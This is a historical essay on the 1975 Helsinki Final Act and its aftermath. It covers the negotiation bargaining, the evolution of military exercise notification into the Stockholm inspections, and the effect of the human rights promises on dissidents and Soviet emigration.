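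At the end of July the seven states presented a more balanced version, which both sides accepted. Governments would carry out Basket III with respect for sovereignty and non-intervention, as the Soviet Union wished, and in line with human rights and their international obligations, as the West wished. If either side cited its own safeguard, it would now remind the other of the opposite one.

The mediators were not impartial about the substance. David Hildyard, the British representative in Geneva when the talks ended, considered Sweden and Switzerland clearly Western in outlook, and agreed with the Russians that in Basket III "there were no neutrals". The seven also had interests of their own, since they valued the consensus rule, which made them equal participants, and wanted the meetings to continue after 1975.

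### Why two unpopular clauses could pass together

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another, so that each side gains something from the package. NATO had planned for this before the Dipoli talks. A November 1972 brief, which Bürgisser and Zala reproduce, advised members to justify every concession by the advantage they could expect in return.

An example shows how linkage works. All the numbers are invented, and they measure how much better or worse off each side would be.

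| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Border clause | +8 | −3 |
| Humanitarian clause | −4 | +7 |
| Both together | +4 | +4 |

Under the consensus rule, neither clause can pass on its own. The West blocks the border clause, which would leave it 3 worse off, and the East blocks the humanitarian clause, which would leave it 4 worse off. If they adopt both, each side ends up 4 better off.

This assumes that everyone keeps their promises. The East gets most of its benefit on the day of signature, when the other governments declare Europe's frontiers inviolable, while the West has to wait for officials to issue visas and let families leave. If communist governments carry out only a share *p* of the humanitarian clause, the West gains 7*p* − 3, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The East gains 8 − 4*p*, which rises as *p* falls, so it has a reason to sign and then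 do as little as possible. If *p* is 30 per cent, for example, the West loses 0.9 and the East gains 6.8.

Follow-up meetings were a way to raise *p*. If the prospect of public criticism raised it from 30 to 60 per cent, the West would gain 1.2 instead of losing 0.9. The East would still gain 5.6, so it could accept the meetings.

Attitudes to follow-up changed during the Geneva talks in the way this example suggests. At first, the Warsaw Pact countries cared most about it. By January 1975, Italian diplomats were trying to revive the subject, and Western interest had grown as the talks succeeded, probably because the West now had promises to check.

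The actual bargaining was more complicated than the example. A French memorandum of July 1975 describes a different trade, in which the West obtained the Basket III clauses by accepting clauses on non-intervention that limited the scope of Basket III. Governments may also have tried to make agreement depend on matters outside the text. In April 1975 a Portuguese ambassador reported rumours that some NATO members had made their signatures conditional on an end to communist activity in Portugal.

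### The deadline, and Malta's veto

After the neutral states' compromise, Soviet diplomats told Austria that they hoped to finish "within a few months", but it took almost a year. Italian negotiators noticed the Soviet position softening in October 1974. By December, the delegates had a text on family reunification, after several Soviet concessions around the time of Leonid Brezhnev's meetings with Gerald Ford and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Moscow wanted the summit held in July, and in May 1975 the Community's foreign ministers discussed how to use the date to put pressure on Moscow over the points still open.

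In Basket III, the British delegation used this pressure to make an offer. It assured Soviet negotiators that the West would ask for nothing more if they made large concessions quickly. Otherwise they faced indefinite delay with no promise of better terms. Hildyard credited the offer with ending many months of impasse. He thought the Soviet Union would have done better to be flexible much earlier, since it stood firm for so long and then gave up a great deal at the end.

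Malta used the same deadline. Its prime minister, Dom Mintoff, had already held up the Blue Book in June 1973 by demanding that Arab states on the Mediterranean join the conference. According to an Israeli report, other delegations then prepared to reach consensus in Malta's absence. Romania persuaded Mintoff to accept that those states could present their views but not take part in decisions. The veto therefore had a limit, because the others might go ahead without a small state that pushed too hard.

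In July 1975 Mintoff tried again. He wanted Soviet and American forces to withdraw gradually from the Mediterranean. Both superpowers opposed him, according to *Negotiating the Helsinki Final Act Soviet Style* (2021), from the American oral history archive ADST. Telegrams published by the US State Department describe "hectic negotiations" on 10 and 11 July. Delegates added two paragraphs promising further contacts on Mediterranean security, as part of a deal that also settled the date of the summit. Mintoff's envoy then demanded one more addition as a condition of Malta's acceptance.

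Governments were already discussing an Italian proposal for a Mediterranean declaration in May 1974, so ADST goes too far in crediting Mintoff's threat with the Act's whole chapter on the Mediterranean. Malta won a promise to continue the dialogue, with the reduction of armed forces in the region among its aims. The other governments refused to set up a supervisory group or to extend the text to the Persian Gulf. Malta still gained a lot for a country with so little power. Its success depended on timing, because Mintoff could now delay a summit that Brezhnev had already made concessions to get, while two years earlier he could have delayed only a conference.

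Negotiators finished the 115-page text in the early hours of 21 July 1975. Nine days later the leaders arrived in Helsinki for a largely ceremonial meeting, where they made speeches and signed it. By then Monaco had joined, bringing the number of participants to 35.

### Did linkage or haste produce the agreement?

Linkage alone does not explain the result, because most Soviet concessions on Basket III did not come when the West gave ground on frontiers. The West provisionally accepted the principle on frontiers in April 1974, but two months later the Basket III negotiations had made little progress. The Swiss officials who met that June concluded that the Nine had missed their opportunity to bargain with the frontiers principle. They also thought any Eastern concessions might come "at the very end of the Geneva phase". Several important concessions did come then, once the summit was at stake.

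This is strong evidence that haste mattered, although most of it comes from Western diplomats who had reason to praise their own tactics. The collection by Bürgisser and Zala includes Polish documents but none from Soviet archives, so it does not show how Moscow weighed meeting the date against getting the wording it wanted.

Western governments could demand Soviet promises about families and journalists because the Blue Book had put those subjects on the agenda and because no summit could take place without Western consent. The border text also remained provisional until the leaders signed, so Moscow could not secure it and then leave the talks. Haste does not explain the Soviet promises, since Soviet leaders had been eager for a conference since 1969 without offering anything similar.

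The invented numbers help to separate the effects of linkage and Soviet haste. Suppose that a summit in July is worth a further 2 to the East. The East can then accept a stronger humanitarian clause, from which it loses 6 instead of 4, and still gain 4 overall. Without the border clause, it would lose overall even with the weaker humanitarian clause, because it would gain 2 from the summit and lose 4 from the clause. On this reading, linkage made an agreement possible, and Soviet haste improved the terms for the West.

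## How did advance notice of military exercises grow into inspections?

Soviet army advisers at the talks had also resisted promises to announce military exercises, apparently because they saw them as a Western trick for getting intelligence equipment into place. In the hurry to finish the Final Act in July 1975, Soviet leaders cut the army out of the last days of this part of the negotiation and agreed to a text it still disliked. This account comes from the US State Department's *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a secret intelligence paper that the United States shared with its allies. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to admit foreign inspectors within 36 hours of a request.

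### Two ways to misread an exercise

An army preparing to attack looks much like an army on exercise. In both cases troops leave their barracks, tanks move by rail and commanders set up field headquarters. A neighbour can dismiss real preparations as training, or mobilise because it mistakes training for an attack.

Soviet planners meant to exploit the first mistake in December 1980, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule in Poland. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, briefed allied generals on an "exercise" in which Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak divisions would move into Poland. *Report of the Chief of the General Staff of the Czechoslovak Army* (Blahník, 1980) records Ogarkov's closing remark that the allies would probably announce the operation under the Final Act, though with less than the required 21 days' notice. According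 to the CIA (1983), the exercise was cover for an intervention by 15 divisions, due to start on 9 December. Soviet leaders never ordered the intervention.

The opposite danger arose in November 1983, when NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Heuser argues in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings* that Western governments thought their exercises were obviously defensive, while their rivals saw possible cover for a surprise attack. The Soviet Union went on nuclear alert, although historians still disagree about how frightened its leaders were. Exercises also worked poorly as deliberate signals. The superpowers held more than 200 land-based nuclear exercises between 1950 and 1990, but the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, found that the other side rarely received the intended message.

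Advance notice is meant to make harmless exercises recognisable. Suppose, for illustration, that armies hold 1,000 harmless large exercises and make 10 preparations for attack, so about 1 per cent of the movements a neighbour sees are dangerous. Governments announce 950 of the harmless exercises, and attackers disguise 5 of their 10 preparations by announcing them as exercises. Of the 55 unannounced movements, 5 are dangerous, or about 9 per cent. Of the 955 announced movements, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.5 per cent. An unannounced movement is therefore a strong warning, but an announcement only halves the suspicion, because an attacker can make one too.

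Suppose that governments announce only 500 of the harmless exercises. The dangerous share is then 1 per cent among both announced and unannounced exercises, so the neighbour learns nothing from whether an exercise was announced. The warning therefore depends on governments announcing their harmless exercises year after year. To find attackers who send false notices, the neighbour needs people on the spot who can compare the troops with the announcement.

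### The terms of 1975

American officials described the measures as essentially their own invention, although according to the briefing in the Ford Library, the smaller European countries had urged their adoption. Soviet diplomats would have preferred to keep specific military measures off the agenda, but they came to see them as one of the concessions an agreement required and bargained hard over the details. When others proposed 60 days' notice, the Soviets answered that five would be enough.

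The Final Act's threshold of 25,000 troops includes amphibious and airborne forces. States that arrange a manoeuvre too late to give 21 days' notice must announce it "at the earliest possible opportunity". Ogarkov's late announcement might have complied with that clause. The notice must state the manoeuvre's purpose, the countries taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates.

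A country whose territory extended beyond Europe, which chiefly meant the Soviet Union, had to announce manoeuvres only if they took place within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant. Governments would invite observers only "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis". The Final Act also describes giving notice as voluntary, but it uses "will" for announcing large manoeuvres and "may" for smaller ones.

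These terms exempted a good deal of military activity from notice. The threshold counted soldiers but not tanks, so an army could exercise with 24,000 troops and 800 tanks ten kilometres from a border without telling anyone. The Soviet army could train 100,000 troops without notice if they were 300 kilometres inside its western frontier. Any government could also send 50,000 troops to new positions unannounced, since the Act left notice of military "movements", as opposed to manoeuvres, to each state's discretion.

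Advisers in the US State and Defense Departments used that last distinction to argue that Reforger, a regular deployment of American troops to Europe, was a movement and needed no notice, according to cables described in Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington. The blog suggests that Washington did the same in 1983, but its author had no cables from that year.

### What governments announced from 1975 to 1986

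Soon after the summit, NATO governments announced two major exercises and several smaller ones, and invited observers to one of the major ones. The Warsaw Pact countries announced no exercises in the first months and ignored NATO's invitations, but NATO (1975) found no evidence that they were evading their promise.

On Sunday 4 January 1976 the Soviet defence ministry called in foreign military attachés to announce Kavkaz, an exercise in the Caucasus with "about 25,000 troops". It chose a Sunday to give exactly 21 days' notice. The ministry invited observers from Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia, treated them courteously and showed them little of military interest. The State Department's analysts thought Kavkaz could have involved well under 25,000 troops, in which case Moscow may have announced it to improve its record. They found no support for press reports that Warsaw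 Pact commanders had trimmed other exercises to stay below the threshold for giving notice.

Observers remained rare. Britain's defence ministry had sent three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres, two in 1978 and one in 1979, according to *Warsaw pact manoeuvres observers* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament.

The crisis in Poland showed that an exercise could put pressure on a neighbour and still comply with the Final Act's rule on notice, which applied only to exercises of more than 25,000 troops. In March 1981, during the Warsaw Pact exercise Soyuz 81, the Polish authorities announced its extension just as talks with Solidarity broke down and the union prepared a general strike (NATO, 1981). Nobody gave notice under the Final Act. The British government told Parliament that it could not call this a breach because it had no evidence that more than 25,000 troops were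 involved (Hansard, 1981). NATO governments did regard the manoeuvres and preparations around Poland as an implicit violation of the principles on threats of force and non-intervention.

Zapad 81, held in the western Soviet Union that September, was a clearer failure. Soviet newspapers put the number of troops at about 100,000. According to Hansard (1982), Moscow gave notice only in the most general terms, invited no observers and did not answer Western requests for more information. The following year the Warsaw Pact announced Shield 82, in Bulgaria, on time, but NATO (1982) complained of incomplete information about the participating countries, the forces and the area. In 1985, Hansard (1985) reported a notice with "minimum details" for a Soviet and East German exercise of more than 25,000 troops, again without observers.

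In an article for the OSCE, Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, gives totals for the exercises announced from 1975 to 1986. Governments announced 72 large manoeuvres and admitted observers to 47 of them, under tight restrictions. They also announced 53 smaller ones and admitted observers to 19. The figures exclude unannounced exercises, so they do not give a rate of compliance. They do show that the practice survived the worst years of East-West relations after Helsinki, though rivals learned much less from it than the rule's drafters had intended.

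### The Stockholm Document

At the Madrid follow-up meeting, which ended in September 1983, the 35 governments agreed to negotiate stronger measures at a separate conference in Stockholm. These had to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe. The conference opened in January 1984. According to the US State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), NATO proposed six measures a week later, including 45 days' notice and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and this disagreement dominated the first eighteen months.

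A substantial agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspection. In the last three days, delegates argued over how large an exercise had to be before notice and observers were compulsory. NATO accepted higher thresholds than it wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The conference had to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the document on 22 September.

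The table compares the two sets of terms.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises requiring notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments |
| Landings and parachute drops | Same 25,000 threshold | At least 3,000 troops |
| Transfers and concentrations of troops | Notice optional | Notice required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
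| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Strip 250 kilometres deep | All territory west of the Urals |
| Observers | Invitations voluntary, on the host's terms | All states invited from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops, with up to two observers each |
| Annual calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | Over 40,000 troops only if in the annual calendar; over 75,000 only if announced a further year ahead |
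| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |

The restriction on very large exercises was a new kind of rule because it prohibited some activities unless a government had announced them in advance. For example, a state could hold an exercise of 100,000 troops in 1989 only if it had told the other states by 15 November 1987. Under these terms, Soviet planners could not have presented an operation like that of December 1980 as a routine exercise, since a force of 15 divisions would have had to appear in the previous year's calendar.

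One exception remained for exercises that commanders ordered without advance notice to their troops, to test their readiness. A government could announce these when they began, and had to admit observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours. The limits on very large exercises still applied.

### How an inspection worked

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out the inspection procedure. A government that doubted another's compliance named an area to inspect and gave its reasons. The other government could dispute the reasons, but this could not delay the inspection. It had to reply within 24 hours and let a team of up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The team then had 48 hours in the area. It could split into two groups, work from the ground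 or the air, and use its own maps, cameras and binoculars. The inspecting government then sent a report to all the participating states.

The host could close military installations and other sensitive points to the inspectors, but had to keep the closed areas small and could not use them to hide an exercise. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

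The two sides argued until the end about whose aircraft inspectors would use. Western governments wanted inspectors to fly in their own planes or, as a compromise, in planes from neutral states. The Soviet side insisted on planes from the inspected country. Robert Barry, the head of the American delegation, described the dispute to Congress and said that a newspaper leak about American willingness to give in had immediately damaged the negotiation (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1986). The final text left the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement and gave inspectors the right to choose the flight path and check the plane's position.

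The document set no penalty for violations. When a senator asked what would happen if inspectors found one, Barry said he expected a political response, such as other governments suspending their own obligations.

In late August 1987, American officers carried out the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Governments also began to observe one another's exercises under the new rules that year. Richter calls the results encouraging, because observers could confirm that the hosts were complying and officers from the two alliances began to meet professionally. But some concealment continued. Thomas Hughes, a scholar of military exercises, mentions complaints in 1989 that Soviet units used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to identify the troops.

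### The Vienna Documents

Barry had left Stockholm without an agreement to exchange information about forces in their normal positions. Soviet negotiators had refused even to identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, though Western governments had routinely identified theirs since 1975. Under the Vienna Document of 1990, governments would tell one another each year how their forces were organised, where they were stationed and what major weapons they had, and others could visit units to check. A government worried by unusual military activity could also demand an explanation.

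New versions followed in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 1992 version lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops and the threshold for observers to 13,000. The 2011 version is the latest, but compliance has since broken down. In 2017, Russia declared 12,700 troops for an exercise that NATO (2017) estimated at 60,000 to 70,000.

### Why did Moscow accept inspection?

Soviet policy on military openness had begun to change before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. By signing the Final Act, the Soviet Union accepted that sharing information about manoeuvres could prevent misunderstandings. State Department analysts considered this acceptance more important than the exact terms. In February 1981 Leonid Brezhnev offered to extend the measures to the Urals if Western states extended their own zone "accordingly". The Madrid mandate of 1983 then committed the Soviet Union in principle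 to making any new measures verifiable. When Gorbachev took office, a conference was already under way and Western states had made detailed proposals.

Earlier practice does not explain why Moscow accepted inspection when it did. Soviet compliance did not steadily improve, as it should have if ten years of notices had gradually made the army more comfortable with openness. The notice for Zapad 81 contained less than the one for Kavkaz five years earlier. According to Hansard (1986), the British government still saw "no significant improvements" in how the Final Act as a whole was carried out in the first half of 1986. Moscow accepted inspection within months of that assessment.

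The evidence for Gorbachev's influence is stronger. The Stockholm talks began to make progress around the time of his first meeting with Ronald Reagan, in November 1985. Barry thought the Soviet concessions might be part of Gorbachev's campaign for openness. The Soviet Union had earlier insisted on a permanent consultative body, and some Western governments had been willing to consider one to make inspection easier to accept. Moscow agreed to inspection without it, so a change in Soviet aims seems a likelier explanation than a successful trade. In December 1987 Gorbachev accepted inspection again in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the superpowers negotiated outside the CSCE.

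Gorbachev's change of policy therefore probably decided whether and when the Soviet Union would accept inspectors. The earlier negotiations and ten years of notices had more influence on the terms it accepted. The Stockholm terms correct the known weaknesses of the 1975 text almost one by one, including its coverage of only a narrow strip of Soviet territory and its omission of tanks and troop movements. Without that experience, a Soviet leader who wanted more openness would not have had such detailed proposals ready to accept.

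### Why the measures did not cap forces

A government could comply with every rule in the Stockholm Document and still double the size of its army. The rules made a surprise attack harder to prepare, but an attacker willing to give up surprise could ignore them.

Governments could agree to announce military exercises because doing so did not limit how many troops they could have. To set a ceiling, rivals have to agree on how many troops each already has and what balance would be fair. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had failed to do that in the Vienna talks on conventional forces, where they could not even settle how many troops the East had in central Europe. A duty to announce exercises needs no such agreement and can apply to large and small armies alike, so neutral countries could accept the same rule as the superpowers.

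Governments that wanted limits on forces negotiated them separately. In March 1989 the 23 members of the two alliances opened talks in Vienna, alongside the talks among all 35 states on confidence-building. The following year they concluded the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Barry had hoped in 1986 that the first inspections of exercises would serve as a model for the "much more demanding task" of monitoring force reductions.

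## Did the human rights promises change anything?

The rule on military exercises specified numbers of troops and days, so other governments could often tell when a state had broken it. The human rights promises contained almost no numbers, so an official who refused someone an exit visa could always claim that the authorities had considered the application favourably before turning it down. Soviet leaders took full advantage of this for about a decade, and jailed or exiled the founders of the group that tried to hold them to the text. Some scholars nevertheless trace the fall of communism in Europe partly to these promises.

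### Human rights and non-intervention in one text

Principle VII of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) lets people practise a religion "alone or in community with others" and promises members of national minorities equality before the law. It also confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Bond considers this clause a valuable tool for dissidents, since a citizen who read the Act and then complained was doing something the government had endorsed. The principle also commits states to act in line with the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to leave one's own country.

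Basket III is narrower. Salitan (1989) points out in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union* that the Act creates no general right to emigrate. The detailed promises in Basket III concern relatives and couples. People allowed to join their families could take their household goods, and applying was not supposed to change anyone's "rights and obligations", which applicants could read as protection against losing their jobs. For other travellers, governments intended only "gradually to simplify" exit and entry procedures.

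The promises on information were just as cautious. A government that expelled a foreign journalist had to give its reasons, and the journalist could ask for a review. The signatories noted that radio broadcasting was expanding and hoped this would continue, in the interest of "mutual understanding among peoples". The United States had wanted a ban on jamming but could not get one. The Soviet Union kept jamming Western stations, and its officials argued that hostile broadcasts did not promote mutual understanding.

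Principle VI was in tension with the human rights promises because it forbade "any intervention, direct or indirect, individual or collective" in a state's domestic affairs. Gromyko described internal laws as "a boundary at the gate of each state", and the former Soviet diplomat Adamishin (2005) quotes this in *The Final Act* as the leadership's general view. Western diplomats could answer that the principle's examples of intervention include armed attack, coercion and help for terrorists, and that asking about a prisoner is none of these. The text supports them on that point, but it gives less support to governments that used trade to apply pressure, because it also forbids economic coercion meant to control how another state exercises its sovereign rights.

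### How citizens used the text

The signatories had promised to publish the Act at home, and the Soviet newspapers *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. The other communist governments published it too, and people began to petition for the rights it listed, according to World History Commons, a teaching collection of historical sources. They could now quote a text their own leader had signed, instead of having to rely on foreign ideas or smuggled documents.

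On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor how the Soviet Union was carrying out the Act. The other founders included Elena Bonner, the wife of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and Anatoly Shcharansky, who had been trying to emigrate to Israel. The group reported violations to the governments that had signed the Act and urged people abroad to form similar groups (National Security Archive, 2006). Activists in Ukraine and Lithuania founded their own groups that November, and others followed in Georgia and Armenia in 1977. The Moscow group's press conferences also gave a platform to new associations, including one that investigated the confinement of dissidents in psychiatric hospitals.

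Soviet citizens had organised around human rights before the Helsinki groups. The notes to *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (2018), a translation of a KGB report, mention the Action Group, the Human Rights Committee and a Soviet section of Amnesty International. But the Helsinki monitors also had an audience in the 34 other governments that had signed the Final Act, which were due to discuss it in Belgrade in 1977.

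In Czechoslovakia, opponents of the government published Charter 77 in January 1977, in which they asked the authorities to respect the Final Act and two United Nations human rights covenants that the country had ratified. In East Germany, people used the Act mainly to ask to leave. Karl-Heinz Nitschke, a doctor in Riesa, collected signatures in 1976 for a petition that cited the Act and demanded the right to emigrate. The police arrested him, and in 1977 the government let him go to West Germany. Letting petitioners leave removed them from East German politics, which may be one reason the country had no organised human rights movement until the 1980s.

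In Washington, Congress created the US Helsinki Commission, with six senators, six representatives and officials from three government departments. The idea more likely came from congresswoman Millicent Fenwick's conversations with dissidents in Moscow in August 1975 than from the Moscow group's appeal in June 1976, which the National Security Archive credits with persuading her. A list of White House papers published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, shows that the bill had already reached the president by 28 May 1976, just over two weeks after the group first met. The commission published the monitors' reports in English, and in 1978 private citizens in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch. Complaints that Soviet officials ignored could now reach American diplomats and newspapers within weeks.

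### The arrest of the monitors

The KGB, the Soviet security police, arrested unusually few human rights activists in 1975 and 1976. The National Security Archive attributes this to concern for détente and for the communist parties of Western Europe, some of which had begun to criticise Soviet repression. In November 1976 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, sent the party leadership its first report on the Moscow group. He complained that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to have the group's information used at Belgrade, and promised to "put an end to their hostile activities".

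On 20 January 1977, the day Jimmy Carter became president, the party's Secretariat approved measures against Orlov and three other monitors. The outspoken support Carter gave Soviet dissidents as president therefore cannot have caused the decision, though Soviet leaders may have expected that support.

In May 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation. Andropov briefed the Politburo, the party's highest committee, on Shcharansky's trial before it began, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *The 1970s*, a collection of Soviet documents. Shcharansky received thirteen years in prison and labour camps. Arrests and sentences rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983. In September 1982 Bonner and the two other members still free in Moscow announced that the group was closing. Another founder, the writer Anatoly Marchenko,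 died in prison in December 1986.

The Czechoslovak police treated the people who wrote Charter 77 in much the same way. The philosopher Jan Patočka, one of its first three spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long interrogations. In 1979 a court sentenced another of the three, the playwright Václav Havel, to four and a half years in prison.

By 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) includes this assessment and a 1990 Russian court ruling that annulled Orlov's conviction. The judges found that Orlov had criticised officials for "noncompliance with specific points of international agreements on human rights", and that such criticism was not a crime. The court of 1978 could have reached the same conclusion from the same Final Act, so the rulings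 differed because of Soviet politics.

### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

The Belgrade meeting was the first scheduled occasion to ask about broken promises, and Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, raised the cases of individual Soviet prisoners by name. Several allied governments thought this needlessly provocative, and the closing document did not mention human rights. Because the meetings worked by consensus, the Soviet Union could keep any criticism out of the text, but it could not stop other delegates from speaking.

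At Madrid, Goldberg's successor, Max Kampelman, and a growing number of allied delegates named many more people. Adamishin, who ran the Soviet Foreign Ministry's First European Department at the time, remembers the meeting as a three-year clash. American diplomats were ready to end it with a statement that the parties had not agreed, and Gromyko seemed willing to accept this. A failure at Madrid would have endangered the Stockholm conference on military security, which the Soviet Union wanted. Adamishin went around Gromyko to an aide of Andropov, who had become general secretary, and Soviet policy changed within days.

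Adamishin is the only witness to this, but his account shows issue linkage helping the human rights promises. The man who had broken up the Moscow group kept the meetings going, even though Western governments used them to complain about the breakup, because he wanted something else from those governments. The Madrid document also strengthened Basket III by asking governments to decide most family reunification applications within six months.

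Years of naming prisoners produced little visible change in how the Soviet Union treated dissidents in general. Arrests peaked in the year the Madrid meeting ended. Shcharansky and Orlov both left the country in 1986 through bargains between the superpowers, and Orlov's release helped settle a spy scandal before the Reykjavik summit. Being named had helped make both men well known enough to be worth bargaining over.

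The Vienna meeting was different because Gorbachev was in power. Bond writes that the communist governments began to take their human rights commitments seriously only then. Soviet diplomats wanted the CSCE to hold a human rights conference in Moscow, and Western governments asked for prisoner releases and more exit visas before they would agree. The Soviet Union stopped all jamming of foreign radio in 1988. Adamishin, by then a deputy foreign minister responsible for human rights, counts this among the concessions that helped the meeting succeed.

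The Vienna document of January 1989 created a complaint procedure. A government could ask another about a human rights case and expect an answer, request a meeting about it, inform the other signatories, and raise it at later conferences. In 1990 the CSCE set a deadline of four weeks for a written answer. The Moscow conference of September and October 1991 cut this to ten days and made a partial exception to the consensus rule. If a state posed a particularly serious threat to its human rights commitments, ten governments acting together could send experts to investigate without its consent.

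The governments meeting in Moscow also settled the old argument about Principle VI by declaring "categorically and irrevocably" that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of every participating state. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months later. The strongest procedures were therefore adopted too late to explain why communist governments changed, and they are better understood as a result of that change.

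### What the emigration figures show

Emigration is a better test than speeches because emigrants were counted. Most of the people the Soviet authorities allowed to leave were Jews and Germans. Applicants normally needed an invitation from a relative in Israel or West Germany, so these departures were officially family reunions. The promise in Basket III also applied to Russians, Ukrainians and people from the Baltic republics, but Salitan notes that they could not leave on the same basis, even though they too had relatives in the West.

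The yearly figures for Jews and their relatives come from Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The table combines those who went to Israel with those who left on Israeli visas but settled elsewhere, mostly in the United States. The German figures from 1976 onwards come from Salitan.

| Year | Jewish emigrants (thousands) | German emigrants (thousands) | Events |
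|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34.8 | | Détente near its height |
| 1974 | 20.6 | | Congress ties trade benefits to emigration |
| 1975 | 13.2 | | Moscow rejects the trade terms; Final Act |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 9.7 | Moscow Helsinki Group begins work |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 9.3 | Arrests of monitors; Belgrade meeting opens |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 8.5 | Trials of Orlov and Shcharansky |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 7.2 | SALT II treaty; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
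| 1980 | 21.5 | 7.0 | Olympic boycott; Madrid meeting opens |
| 1981 | 9.5 | 3.8 | Martial law in Poland |
| 1982 | 2.7 | 2.1 | Moscow group closes |
| 1983 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Madrid meeting ends |
| 1984 | 0.85 | 0.9 | Stockholm conference opens |
| 1985 | 1.15 | 0.5 | Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Reykjavik summit; Vienna meeting opens |
| 1987 | 8.2 | 14.5 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
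| 1988 | 19.0 | 30.1 (to September) | End of jamming |

The Final Act had little visible effect on Jewish emigration. About 100,000 Jews and their relatives emigrated from 1972 to 1975, and about 111,000 in the next four years. The total fell to 35,000 for 1980 to 1983, though the same promises still applied. The tighter wording agreed at Madrid did not help either, and Jewish emigration fell by about a third in the following year.

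Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union followed relations between the superpowers more closely than it followed the Helsinki promises. It dropped by 58 per cent in the year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, says many observers attributed the fall to Carter's reaction to the invasion. On this view, Moscow let people leave when it hoped for trade or arms control in return, and cut emigration when it had nothing left to gain.

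Salitan argues that domestic policy, not Soviet relations with the West, decided how many people could emigrate. Jewish emigration rose quickly in the late 1970s while Soviet relations with Washington were getting worse. German emigration fell by a quarter between 1976 and 1979, although Soviet relations with West Germany were improving. In Salitan's account, the departure of educated Jews in the 1970s opened up jobs for other nationalities and eased ethnic tension. By the early 1980s officials were worried about labour shortages, and many of the Germans were workers they wanted to keep.

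The German figures are strong evidence that emigration did not simply rise and fall with diplomatic relations. But labour shortages develop slowly, so they do not easily explain why Jewish emigration collapsed in a single year. Soviet leaders may also have hoped that more exit visas in 1978 and 1979 would help win US Senate approval for the SALT II treaty, which would explain a rise while relations were poor. Domestic concerns probably determined who could leave, while diplomacy had more influence on when they could go.

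The promises of 1975 are not the main cause in either account. The CIA's 1985 assessment lists encouraging people to emigrate among the KGB's methods of silencing dissent, so a rise in emigration was not always a sign of compliance. Arrests and emigration both rose in 1979.

Gorbachev's first two years also fit the barometer theory poorly. He met Ronald Reagan in Geneva in 1985 and in Reykjavik in 1986, but emigration stayed near its lowest point. It rose sharply only in 1987, for Jews and Germans at the same time, which suggests a general decision in Moscow to allow more emigration. About 200,000 Jews and their relatives left in 1990. Heitman, in *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads*, attributes their departure largely to economic disorder and fear of antisemitism. People could leave because the government had relaxed its rules, but the number who left reflects conditions in the Soviet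 Union more than respect for the Final Act.

### The Helsinki effect and its critics

The political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communist rule. In Thomas's account, the Act changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, connect this thesis with what political scientists call the boomerang effect, in which a government signs a promise to gain some international benefit and its citizens then demand that it keep its word. When it refuses, the citizens turn to foreign governments, which add their own pressure.

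The historian Sarah Snyder puts more emphasis on the people who made this happen. Snyder's 2011 study describes a "Helsinki network" of dissidents, members of Congress, diplomats and private groups who carried information from Soviet apartments to the conference table. Snyder argues that their work kept human rights on the Western agenda, so Gorbachev had to improve the Soviet record if he wanted better relations with the West. The bargaining at Vienna over the Moscow conference is good evidence for this view.

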